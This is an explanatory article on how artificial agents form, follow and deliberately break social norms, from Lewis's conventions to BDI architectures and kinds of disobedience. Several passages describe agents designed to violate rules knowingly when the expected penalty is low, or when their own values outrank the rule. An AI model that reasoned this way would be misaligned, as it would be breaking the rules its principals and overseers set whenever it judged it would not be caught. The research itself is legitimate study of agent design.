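# How artificial agents learn, break and change social norms

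## What a norm is among artificial agents

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve goals. Some agents are simple simulated learners that repeat whatever has worked before. Others, called language-model agents, use a large language model to choose their actions. A multiagent system is one in which many agents share an environment, such as delivery robots in one building or trading programs in one market. These agents often settle on common rules of conduct, which researchers call norms.

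Norms keep agents from interfering with one another. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) points out that they also save computation, because an agent that knows the usual action can take it without weighing every alternative. But writers on the subject use "norm" to mean what most agents do, what agents hold one another to, or what a rulebook prescribes. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

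### Two robots in a corridor

Picture an office building where delivery robots carry parcels along narrow corridors. Two robots that meet head-on can just squeeze past each other. Each must choose, at the same moment and without exchanging messages, whether to keep to its own left or its own right. If both keep left they pass, and if both keep right they pass. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up on the same side of the corridor and block each other. Score a clean pass as 1 for each robot and a jam as 0:

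| | Robot B keeps left | Robot B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention around a game with these payoffs. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies the game to drivers choosing a side of the road.

If every robot keeps left, a robot that switches to the right on its own scores 0 at each meeting instead of 1, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true of switching to the left when every robot keeps right, and nothing in the table favours one side over the other. Game theorists call each of these states a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a robot that departs alone scores less.

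The same arithmetic applies to a whole fleet in which robots meet at random and a share *p* of them keep left. Keeping left earns an average of *p* per meeting and keeping right earns 1 − *p*, so the side with the majority, however small, is the better choice for every robot. At exactly one half, both choices earn ½. In a fleet where 90 per cent keep left, a robot that switches to the right cuts its average from 0.9 to 0.1. Once a fleet has settled on a side, the choice is therefore hard to change, even though the other side would have worked just as well.

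### Conventions, social norms and prescribed norms

"All keep left" is a convention, a shared behaviour that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do. Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, is stricter. It requires that everyone conform to the regularity and expect everyone else to. Everyone must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each must prefer that everyone conform if all but one do, and would have the same preference about some incompatible alternative if that were the established practice. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

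Few artificial agents could meet that last condition. A robot that repeats whichever side has earned it more reward has no beliefs about other robots' beliefs. Philosophers have also doubted that people need to meet the condition. In an example from the same entry, Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Burge argues that the language is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation, not in what the members believe. On that view, a fleet that keeps left follows a convention if keeping right would have worked as well, even if no robot represents the alternative. A simple learner "wants to follow" a convention only in the sense that the action scores higher.

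Robots in the same building can also meet in a corridor too narrow for passing. Loaded robots reverse slowly, so when a loaded robot meets an empty one there, the fleet does best if the empty one backs out. Suppose backing out lowers the empty robot's payoff by 1 and raises the loaded one's by 3, and each robot is the loaded one half the time. If all robots give way when empty, each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per meeting. If none do, each averages 0. But a robot that never gives way, in a fleet where the others do, averages 3/2. Unlike with the passing side, each robot gains by breaking the rule while the others follow it, even though the rule benefits them all.

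In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls such situations mixed-motive games and argues that social norms exist to deal with them. A social norm is a shared standard that members of a group maintain by reacting to those who follow or break it. People's reactions range from gossip to ostracism, while robots might refuse to give way to a unit that never gives way itself. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for a violation or any reward they give for compliance.

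Bicchieri defines social norms by the beliefs behind people's reactions. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and have a conditional preference for conforming to it. They prefer to conform if they believe that enough others do so (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to (a normative expectation). Some members also need the prospect of a sanction.

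"Ought" can express prudence or obligation, and only obligation counts towards a normative expectation. Drivers ought to keep to the usual side because they may die otherwise, which Bicchieri treats as mere prudence. Someone cutting a cake for a group ought to cut equal slices because the others believe that person is obliged to be fair. A robot choosing its passing side therefore needs only an empirical expectation, whereas an empty robot needs some further reason to accept the disadvantage of backing out.

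The distinction between conventions and social norms holds at least for simulated learners that respond only to their own payoffs. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who departs from one acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could in theory keep up a convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone. Her case is hypothetical for people, but these simulated learners are an actual example.

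A prescribed norm is an explicit obligation, prohibition or permission, written down in a form that agents or institutions can read. The building's manager creates one by adding "keep left in corridors" to a rule file that every robot loads. The rule applies from then on, whether or not the robots follow it. One behaviour can fall under all three headings. A fleet may drift into keeping left, its robots may begin to penalise those that keep right, and the manager may then write the practice down.

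### Three hard cases

Animals that all gather at the only water hole for miles around are not following any kind of norm, because each would go there even if the others stayed away. *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira, Dignum and colleagues, 2013) classes patterns that come only from an individual's interaction with its environment as habits, and Bicchieri makes the same point about brushing one's teeth in the morning. The gathering also fails Lewis's requirement of an alternative, since there is no other hole to choose. The same is true of robots that gather at the only charging socket in a building. However, the order in which the animals drink could be a social norm if they drove off any that drank out of turn.

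A speed limit that nobody obeys is still a prescribed norm, but it is not a convention, because the shared behaviour is missing. It may also be a social norm, since Bicchieri's definition allows a social norm to exist without being followed. Drivers who would slow down if they saw others doing so, and thought others expected it of them, are conditional followers. If there are enough of them, the social norm exists, but they don't follow it because the empirical expectation fails. If drivers would speed whatever the others did, there is only the prescribed norm. An observer who sees only the speeding cannot tell these cases apart. Bicchieri's own example is a society where bribery is common and tolerated, even though laws forbid bribing officials and many citizens personally condemn it.

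Queueing is a social norm. Each person would get served sooner by pushing in, so self-interest alone does not sustain the queue. People queue because they see others queueing and know that others think they should, and others complain when someone pushes in. A notice saying "queue here" adds a prescribed norm, and the side of the door on which the line forms is a convention.

### Two research traditions, two meanings

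Lewis's book appeared in 1969. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied norms as strategies that spread or die out over repeated games. In his account, a norm exists where individuals usually act in a certain way and others often punish those who do not. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz brought norms into computer science in 1992 as "social laws". The introductory paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) explains that a social law limits each agent to a subset of the strategies open to it, much as traffic rules limit drivers. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi widened the subject in 1995 by treating norms as constraints on behaviour and also as goals and obligations that an agent could hold in mind and reason about.

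In most simulation studies of how norms arise, a norm is simply a behaviour that has become common. Morris-Martin and colleagues use this definition but also question it. The agents in these studies usually have no representation of a norm. They learn which action brings the most reward, and an observer concludes that a norm has emerged when enough of them act the same way.

In work on explicit rules, *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines a norm as a principle of right action that binds the members of a group, and expressly sets aside the dictionary sense of a typical pattern or widespread practice. Under this definition, "the norm here is to keep left" means that members of the group are obliged to keep left, whereas in research that treats norms as patterns of behavior, it means that most of them do.

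Using separate terms avoids confusing common behaviour with rules. A dominant norm is a behaviour that at least a stated share of the society follows, regardless of beliefs or duties. A prescribed norm is an explicit rule. A robot that keeps right in a fleet where 95 per cent keep left is behaving unusually, but it has broken a rule only if a social or prescribed norm requires it to keep left.

A common behaviour can become an obligation. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, Conte and Castelfranchi describe agents that come to believe a behaviour is prescribed and conform for that reason. The agents' conformity then spreads the belief to others.

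### The stages of a norm's life

Researchers divide a norm's career in slightly different ways, but most accounts include creation, spreading, recognition, adoption, enforcement, and change or decay.

A norm can be created deliberately, as when a manager writes a rule or a designer adds an agent to the society to promote one. In many simulations, though, the "new norm" is just the side that a robot picked at random on its first run. The norm then spreads by one of three routes that biologists and anthropologists know from human culture: from parents to offspring, from leaders to followers, or between peers. A replacement robot may inherit the settings of the unit it replaces, a lead robot may instruct its team, or robots may copy the side that works for those they meet.

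Recognition means identifying a rule as a rule, either because another agent communicates it or because the agent infers it from what others do and what they punish. Adoption is the decision to accept the rule, which normally involves checking it against the agent's goals and the norms it already holds. In some designs, the agent decides once and always applies the norm afterward, while in others it decides again on each occasion. A simple learner skips both steps and just repeats actions it has seen or sampled.

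Enforcement attaches consequences to a forbidden act but leaves the act possible. As circumstances change, a norm may lose its followers, take a new form or become written law. Some researchers therefore describe the life of a norm as a cycle, in which the decay of one norm makes room for the next.

Hardly any studies follow a norm through its whole cycle. Morris-Martin and colleagues observe that research on explicit norms typically stops once an agent has adopted the rule and does not measure how many others have adopted it. Simulations of simple learners measure how many agents follow a norm, but these agents have no recognition or adoption steps to study. The two bodies of evidence therefore cover different parts of the cycle, and combining them requires an assumption that neither has tested.

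### How many followers make a norm

Experimenters running simulations say that a norm has emerged when the share of agents choosing the same action reaches a threshold they fixed in advance. Most of the studies that Morris-Martin and colleagues reviewed used 90 per cent. A few required 100 per cent, which is hard to reach, and one counted a norm as emerged once it had more followers than any competitor. A 2011 survey by Savarimuthu and Cranefield found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent.

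Two studies that both report "emergence" may be describing very different societies if they use different standards for what counts as a norm. In a fleet of robots where 60 per cent keep left and 40 per cent keep right, no norm has emerged by a 90 per cent standard. If the norm is whichever behaviour has the most followers, it is keeping left. By a 35 per cent standard, both behaviours are norms, although they contradict each other. When these robots meet at random, the chance that two of them match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected if every robot tossed a coin. If 90 per cent keep left, the chance rises to 0.82, but almost one meeting in five still ends in a jam.

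A single percentage also doesn't show where the dissenters are. If the 10 per cent that keep right all work in an annexe and never meet the rest, no robots collide. The literature calls a local practice like the annexe's a sub-convention. It can persist through an entire simulation because its followers seldom deal with outsiders. If the same robots worked throughout the main building, they would cause all the jams in the calculation above.

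Morris-Martin and colleagues also found little or no discussion of how long a behaviour must stay above the threshold. Most studies record emergence as soon as the behaviour reaches the threshold and assume that it will last. A fleet that reached 90 per cent on the left would count as a success even if it returned to an even split an hour later. Any report of emergence should therefore state the threshold and, ideally, how long the behaviour stayed above it.

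### The 2005 definition

For systems with explicit rules, the field has a definition that does not depend on how many agents follow a norm. It came from the first workshop on normative multiagent systems, held in Hatfield, England, in 2005, and Boella and colleagues published it in 2006. They define a normative multiagent system as a multiagent system combined with one or more normative systems, or bodies of norms. The agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", and the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents may change those norms.

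One half of the definition excludes a fleet of learners that has gradually come to keep left, because no robot or rule file contains the norm. The other half excludes a fleet with "keep left" wired into its steering, because the robots have nothing to decide. To meet the definition, the robots need a rule that they or the system can read, the ability to go right when they judge it worthwhile, and a way to amend the rule, such as a vote. The definition doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so both a language-model agent with the rule in its instructions and a program that reasons in formal logic could meet it.

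One practical reason to let agents break norms is that a designer who rules out every forbidden act in the specification has no way to state what should happen if one occurs anyway. Balke and colleagues add the conceptual argument that a norm nobody could violate is no longer a norm, just as it makes no sense to forbid a contradiction. They compare a train that anyone can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection, with a metro station that uses ticket barriers to prevent violations, an approach the field calls regimentation. Even the metro doesn't prevent every violation, because a determined passenger can break through the barrier. Barriers also work only for prohibitions, such as keeping a robot out of a room, and can't enforce obligations, such as delivering a parcel on time.

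The requirement that agents be able to modify norms was the more distinctive one. An earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo already allowed for violations, but Boella and colleagues rejected it as an account of normative multiagent systems, partly because it gave agents no control over the set of norms. Two years later, the second workshop went further. Its definition, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen report in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (2008), lists the mechanisms that such a system needs, including mechanisms to create, communicate, modify and enforce norms and to detect violations. The system needs to detect violations because norms that emerge among the agents have no central authority to notice when an agent breaks one.

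## How an agent decides to break a norm

An agent can decide to break a norm only if its designers rely on enforcement rather than regimentation, which would make the violation impossible. Regimentation can work from outside the agent, as the metro's ticket barriers do, or from within. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe an external guard function that blocks any step into a norm-violating state while the system runs, and agents that are programmed to always comply.

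### Enforcement or hard limits

The argument for enforcement starts from the fact that no designer can foresee every case. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why norms should be flexible constraints with the example of people who went out during COVID-19 lockdowns because they felt they had to see their families. Norms also conflict. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a person who has a duty to be both honest and polite when the honest answer would be rude. An agent unable to break either duty could not answer.

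*Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a software assistant that plans car journeys. Traffic rules differ between regions and change over time, and sometimes no route satisfies both the driver's requirements and every rule. If the assistant could never break a rule, it would then have no route to offer. If the driver instead had to specify in advance how far to respect each rule, the driver would be making the decisions and would have to reprogram the assistant whenever the rules changed.

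Enforcement works badly, however, where a single breach would be catastrophic. A sanction comes after the act, so it may discourage the next breach or help pay for the damage, but it can't undo an explosion. Agents that decide for themselves will also sometimes decide wrongly. Suppose, for illustration, that robots in chemical plants misjudge one in 10,000 decisions about whether to open a safety valve. A thousand robots making 100 such decisions a day would make ten mistakes daily, which is too many for a safety valve, though the same error rate would be tolerable for train tickets.

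Designers can combine the two approaches by regimenting the few acts that would cause irreparable harm and enforcing the other norms. The drawback is that a hard limit also holds in unforeseen cases where breaking it would be right. Whether that matters depends on how likely such cases are, compared with the chance that an agent free to break the limit would do so by mistake. The literature on norm-aware agents covers the value of flexibility in much more depth than where to put the hard limits.

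### What a belief-desire-intention agent lacks

Most agents that reason about norms extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Beliefs are the agent's model of the world, desires are outcomes it might pursue, and intentions are courses of action it has committed to. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent perceives its surroundings, updates its beliefs, works out which desires it could now achieve, selects some of them and commits to plans for achieving them.

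The plans usually come from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan specifies what triggers it, under what condition it can be used, and which steps to take. A delivery robot might have two plans for reaching the second floor. One uses the lift and applies only if the robot believes that the lift works. The other uses a ramp. Once the robot commits to the ramp, it doesn't reconsider that choice at every step. This design separates intentions from desires because intentions give the agent's behaviour that stability.

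Nothing in the cycle refers to norms. Suppose an agent's plan for taking the train is to go to the station, board, wait and get off. It will travel without a ticket, but it hasn't decided to break a rule, because it has no representation of the rule. Criado and colleagues set out the further abilities an agent needs to break a rule knowingly. Besides recognising the norm and deciding whether to adopt it, the agent must represent it explicitly, work out whether it applies to the current case, and then decide whether to comply.

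Writing norms down separately from the agent's program also helps agents that move between societies. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015) that an agent may enter a setting its designers knew nothing about, and that it can adapt only if it receives the local norms as explicit rules.

To apply a general norm, the agent creates an instance of it for each case. In the driving example, one norm requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain, and those who don't face a fine. When a weather service reports a 75 per cent chance of heavy rain in an area, the assistant creates an instance for that area and gives it a relevance of 0.75. The instance expires when the rain stops.

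### Four designs from 1999 to 2015

In 1999 Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur proposed an architecture for agents that could follow norms deliberately and violate them intelligently. Such an agent could adopt a norm that others had communicated to it and use it as a goal governing its own reasoning. The norm could then influence which goals the agent formed and which plans it chose. They identified the tasks the agent must perform, but Criado and colleagues note that the proposal included no concrete mechanism for deciding whether to comply.

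The BOID architecture of 2001 is named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts from its observations and applies belief rules until none is left. It then applies one rule from the next component in its priority order and returns to the belief rules to work out what follows. The agent can't apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts something already established, so when two components conflict, it follows the one that comes earlier in the order.

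In the architecture of Broersen and colleagues, an agent resolves conflicts among its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires by ranking them. They call an agent selfish if it ranks desires above obligations, and social if it ranks obligations above desires. An office worker who wants to smoke at a desk in a non-smoking area will smoke if selfish but not if social. The four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but the architecture uses only the six that put beliefs first, because letting desires override beliefs would be wishful thinking. Even a social agent can break an obligation if it ranks its earlier intentions higher. For example, if it has decided to go to the cinema, it will go even when it ought to visit its mother, unless something makes it reconsider.

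An agent that settles conflicts one at a time can choose badly. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty arises only once Al has dropped the task, yet it should affect whether he drops it, since failing to tell Bob might be worse for Al than failing to do the task. The full version of BOID therefore works out complete alternative outcomes before selecting one. But its priority order is fixed in advance, and the size of a sanction does not directly affect it. Its agents violate a norm only when it conflicts with something else.

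Sanctions are central to N-2APL, a programming language presented in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012). An organisation sends each agent its obligations, and each obligation specifies a state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction for missing it. The agent treats the obligation as a goal whose priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. It then goes through its possible plans from the highest priority down, keeping each plan that it can finish on time alongside those already kept and that doesn't violate a higher-priority prohibition.

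Suppose an agent has agreed to review two conference papers and will be blacklisted if it is late. If a family emergency arises that it ranks higher, it deals with that first and reviews the papers if there is time. If it has time for only one review, it writes the one with the greater penalty for lateness, even if the other is due sooner. It knowingly breaks the other obligation and accepts the penalty.

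In N-2APL, achieving one higher-priority goal is always better than achieving any number of lower-priority ones. This strict ranking is used partly because it makes scheduling faster. Finding the best possible schedule is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases as the number of plans grows. With strict ranking, the time needed grows only with the square of the number of plans, but the resulting schedule can be worse than the best one. For example, given three equally important plans, the agent may keep one that clashes with the other two, even though dropping it would have let the agent carry out both. The language also assumes that the agent knows in advance exactly how long each plan will take.

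The fourth design, ν-BDI (pronounced roughly "new BDI"), checks the effects of plans before choosing among them. The agent simulates each available plan, counts the norms that it would fulfil or violate, and calculates:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

The base utility is the value of achieving the goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the method with software that assists an emergency team during a flood. The team must isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and one norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. A second norm obliges the team to send the services from a nearby area, here area 2, 3 or 4. The plan has six versions. Evacuating people to area 2 and sending services from area 5 violates both norms and scores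 −2. Evacuating people to area 3 and sending services from area 4 fulfils both and scores 2. The other four versions each fulfil one norm and violate the other, so they score 0.

These scores give every norm a weight of 1 and leave out base utility. If area 2 were so much closer that evacuating there added 3 to the base utility, a version that scored 0 would score 3, and the agent would knowingly send people into an unsafe area. Whether that would be sensible depends entirely on the designer's choice of weights. The formula also uses a single violation weight, so a trivial breach lowers the score as much as a serious one.

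A designer can make ν-BDI agents fully compliant by setting the base utilities and the fulfilment weight to zero and discarding any plan with a negative score. This is a form of regimentation inside the agent. Unlike a locked door, it stops only the violations that the agent foresees, and the simulation assumes that every action succeeds and has its intended effects.

### From a written norm to a tree of choices

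According to Winikoff and colleagues, N-2APL and ν-BDI agents can violate norms intentionally, but neither design lets a norm add a step to an existing plan, such as buying a ticket before boarding a train. Both also require changes to the software platform that runs the agents. Winikoff and colleagues' own method adds norms to agents written in existing BDI languages, mainly Jason in their implementation.

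The method begins with a norm in the ADICO format, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995. The letters stand for five parts, with the I taken from "aim":

| Part | What it specifies | In the train-ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| **A**ttributes | Who the norm applies to | Passengers on public transport |
| **D**eontic | Must, must not or may | Must |
| A**i**m | The action or state in question | Have a valid ticket |
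| **C**ondition | When the norm applies | When riding public transport |
| **O**r else | What follows a violation | Pay a fine |

The "or else" part is usually another norm. A passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and a further norm can set the penalty for not paying. The chain ends with a punishment that someone can impose by force.

In the example, an agent's goal is to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car, use a ride-sharing service, or take public transport. Programmers can draw these options as a goal-plan tree, in which a goal branches into alternative plans and each plan branches into the steps it requires.

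The first step of the method turns the norm into a small tree of its own with three branches. If the norm requires buying a ticket, the agent does nothing on the "violate" branch and buys a ticket on the "conform" branch, while the "not applicable" branch covers anyone who isn't a paying passenger. A prohibition, such as a norm against phone calls on trains, reverses the first two, so the agent makes the call on the "violate" branch and does nothing on the "conform" branch.

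Next, the programmer links the agent's plans to the norm's tree at a point where the agent can still comply. If the agent can buy tickets online at any time, the programmer can link the whole public transport plan to the tree. If only the station sells tickets, the link must be at a particular step in the plan. For a prohibition, the programmer replaces each occurrence of the forbidden act with a link to the tree, so that the agent can't perform the act without first deciding whether to obey the norm.

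The third step labels each option with its relevant consequences, which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings. Driving is fast and has a medium cost, while public transport is slower but sustainable. The "violate" branch is labelled with an expected fine and loss of reputation, and the "conform" branch with the price of the ticket, marked as spending for the public good. The public transport plan inherits the consequences of the norm linked to it, so the agent takes them into account when it compares public transport with driving.

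Finally, the running agent chooses an option to which it prefers no other available option. Its preferences only have to avoid circles, such as preferring the train to the car, the car to walking and walking to the train. They don't have to be numerical or rank every pair of options.

The commuting agent prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so public transport ranks equal to driving on speed. On the example's scale of relative costs, ride-sharing costs 3, driving 2, the anticipated fine 1.5 and a ticket 1. The agent multiplies the ticket's cost by a factor that reflects its attitude to public spending. If the factor is below 1.5, for example 0.5, the agent buys a ticket. If it is above 1.5, for example 2, the weighted cost of the ticket exceeds the anticipated fine and the agent knowingly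 travels without one.

A norm can also change the agent's whole plan. In another run, Winikoff and colleagues made driving cheaper than either the ticket or the anticipated fine. An agent unaware of the norm would still have taken the train because it looked free, but the norm-aware agent drove. Agents that didn't value sustainability drove or used ride-sharing anyway, so they never had to decide whether to buy a ticket.

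The method can also make an agent break a norm only as a last resort. Winikoff and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to work from home up to three days a week and has used up its allowance. It sets out for the office, but the journey fails and it is running late for a meeting. Because it ranks punctuality above the limit on home working, it breaks the norm and works from home.

These examples show that the same program can comply, violate or change its plans as its preferences vary. They don't show how often agents would break norms, because the programmers chose the costs and preferences behind each result. The loss of reputation on the "violate" branch didn't affect the choice, since the stated preferences compare only speed, sustainability and cost. Winikoff and colleagues also didn't test the method on a large system or measure how much it slows an agent down.

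Prohibitions are also difficult to handle when they forbid a state rather than an action. "Do not board without a ticket" forbids an action, which the programmer can find in the plans. But to obey "Do not be on a train without a ticket", the agent must predict where its actions will lead, which standard BDI platforms don't do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, which often works but isn't strictly equivalent.

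### The expected-cost rule

A simpler rule compares what an agent loses by complying with what it loses on average by violating the norm. Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine for travelling without one is 60, and inspectors check 4 per cent of journeys. Travelling without a ticket then costs an average of 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 per journey. This is less than 3, so an agent that minimises its expected loss doesn't buy a ticket. If each violation also harms its reputation by the equivalent of 1, the total rises to 3.4 and it buys one.

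If the agent loses reputation only when an inspector catches it, a loss of 1 adds just 0.04 to the expected cost of each journey, and violation remains cheaper at 2.44. The loss would have to exceed 15 to change the decision, because 0.04 × (60 + 15) = 3.

The result is also sensitive to the inspection rate. At 5 per cent the expected fine equals the price of the ticket, so an agent that estimates 4 per cent when the true rate is 6 makes the wrong choice by its own standard. The rate may be hard to estimate, because the inspectors may be agents too, with their own motives and a limited ability to detect violations. The expected fine also doesn't show whether the agent can afford the actual fine. An agent with only 20 to spend can't pay a fine of 60, however small the expected fine is.

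A more serious omission is the harm to others. Fare evasion costs the railway money, but the calculation omits that loss unless the designer adds it. The rule also treats the fine as a price, so without inspections the agent would have no reason to buy a ticket. Yet people follow some norms that carry no sanction or reward. In *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) argues against reducing norms to sanctions, incentives and utility.

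Criado and colleagues include some of the missing motives. Their agent scores each norm from −1 to 1 on three factors: how complying would affect its own goals, what sanctions or rewards it expects, and internalised emotions such as shame and honour. A weighted average of the scores gives its willingness to comply. If the average is above a threshold, the agent forms a desire to comply, and if it is below the negative of that threshold, the agent forms a desire to violate the norm. In between, it ignores the norm.

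Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scores are −0.2 for self-interest, 0.1 for sanctions and 0.6 for emotion, and that the threshold is 0.1. With equal weights, the average is about 0.17, which is above the threshold, so the agent wants to comply. If emotion has no weight, the average falls to −0.05 and the agent ignores the norm. The weights represent the agent's personality, so the designer still chooses how much shame should count.

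*Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* (Kammler, Mellema and Dignum, 2022) describes an agent that decides whether a violation is acceptable by comparing the values that the norm promotes or undermines with its own. If it finds the violation unacceptable, it looks for another action, then for a new plan, and gives up the goal if both searches fail. The paper's example is a restaurant owner facing a pandemic limit on the number of guests. The limit promotes safety, but the owner cares more about power and achievement, and bends the rule when regular customers arrive at a full restaurant. The agent can decide without estimating the fine, but the example shows that reasoning from values doesn't guarantee good conduct.

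### Breaking a minor norm to avoid a graver breach

An agent sometimes breaks one norm to keep another. *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2017) gives an example in which a drone, a helicopter and patrol boats protect a harbour. The drone should not reveal its location. If an unauthorised boat enters the restricted area, at least one agent must intercept it, and if none does, they must report it to headquarters. The drone can't intercept a boat without revealing its location.

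If the helicopter can intercept the boat, the drone can continue watching and nobody breaks a norm. If the helicopter is low on fuel, the drone should intercept and reveal its location, because revealing its location is one of the least serious violations, while leaving the boat neither intercepted nor reported is the most serious. The agents can't be sure what will happen next, so they have to plan together for several possible outcomes. For example, the drone's position may remain known for some time after it reveals itself, which adds further minor violations.

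The duty to report an unintercepted boat is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another norm has been violated. Gasparini and colleagues give a simpler example from rules for holiday cottages, which forbid fences but require any fence that does exist to be white. Such obligations give an agent reason to prefer some outcomes to others even after it has broken a norm. A system that recorded only whether the agent had complied would treat a white fence and a black one alike.

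A planner can represent severity by giving each violation a fine and adding up the fines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revealing the drone's position carries a fine of 10 and ignoring an intruder carries a fine of 100. The planner might then let the boat through to avoid revealing the drone's position eleven times, because those fines would total 110. Gasparini and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an additive fallacy and rank violations by level instead. They compare the levels to security classifications, under which leaking one document from a higher class is worse than leaking any number from a lower one.

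The planner first minimizes violations at the most serious level, then reduces those at less serious levels without allowing more violations at the levels above. In experiments, a search method that concentrated on the most critical states produced plans as good as those from existing methods and halved the running time on the hardest problem.

Under strict levels, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of a serious violation justifies any number of minor ones. The drone might reveal itself every day to guard against a very unlikely intrusion. Adding up fines avoids this problem, but it allows enough small violations to outweigh a disaster. N-2APL has the first weakness because it ranks goals and sanctions, and ν-BDI has the second because it sums weighted violations.

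## Kinds of deliberate violation and the responses they call for

Two driverless taxis exceed a speed limit of 50 km/h. One is trying to finish an ordinary trip sooner, while the other is carrying a passenger with a medical emergency. A speed camera would record the same violation in both cases, though most people would want to fine only the first taxi. In this field, an institution is the agent or software framework that monitors and enforces norms. To treat the two taxis differently, it needs information about why each one was speeding.

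Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, divide disobedience, or intentional violation, into four types. They distinguish these from one another, and from unintentional violation, by four features:

| | Argument offered | Publicity | Attitude to the sanction | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct violation** | None | Hides the act | Wants to avoid it | None |
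| **Justified exception** | Justification | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | The obligation will turn out not to apply |
| **Civil disobedience** | Explanation | Wants others to see | Accepts it | The rule will change |
| **Trolling** | None | Wants others to see | Accepts it | The sanction will change |
| **Unintentional violation** | Excuse | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | None |

"Excuse", "justification" and "explanation" have technical meanings here. An excuse is an argument that the agent could not have obeyed, for example because its map lacked a new speed limit. The philosopher Bernard Gert recognised limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure as the four sources of excuses. A justification is a reason why the institution should not punish an agent that chose to break the norm. An explanation is an account of how the violation came about. Slavkovik and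 colleagues use the term for the arguments of civil disobedients, who admit that they could have obeyed and don't ask to escape the sanction.

### Testing the types on cases

A taxi that speeds along an empty, dry road to save time commits a direct violation. By the expected-cost reasoning described earlier, it expects either to escape notice or to gain more than the fine. Manufacturers can build in such behaviour. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) cites an "assertive" driving mode that Tesla announced, in which a car may roll through a stop where traffic law generally requires a complete halt.

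Another direct violator is a household robot that goes to its charger because its battery is low, although its owner, who has had two beers, has just asked for a third. The owner may be too drunk to notice. The table lists no argument for direct violators, but Slavkovik and colleagues also write that these violators can offer excuses or explanations. A low battery sounds like an excuse, but if the institution accepted it as one, it would record a deliberate choice as unintentional.

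The taxi that speeds its sick passenger to a hospital makes a justified exception. So does a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go forward on a green light, but which moves the other way because it detects a car running the red. Both agents would act the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Gert's test for such cases is whether impartial, reasonable agents would publicly allow the violation, and Slavkovik and colleagues think all such agents would allow both. The taxi's speeding may still be punished, though. According to Singh and Singh, the authorities may overlook speeding to a hospital if nobody else is harmed, but probably not if somebody is, and the taxi can't know the outcome when it decides to speed.

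The guide dog's case also differs in that the dog breaks only a general duty to obey its user. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) treats refusing a command as a separate problem from breaking a norm. Norms rest on reasons or values, whereas users needn't justify their requests and have few ways to punish a machine that refuses. According to the paper, the guide dog's user should not be able to override a refusal that prevents serious harm, but should be able to override one that protects only the user.

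In the example of civil disobedience, a social media platform bans explicit images, including images of female nipples. Activists openly post them anyway, because the ban also affects videos about breast self-examination and pictures that help to normalise breastfeeding. They accept being banned and argue that the rule should change. The activists appear to be people, and the artificial agent is the moderator that bans them, so the case tests how an artificial institution should respond to protest. Singh and Singh thought in 2023 that protesting was beyond the multiagent systems of the time, because it requires a historical understanding of a society.

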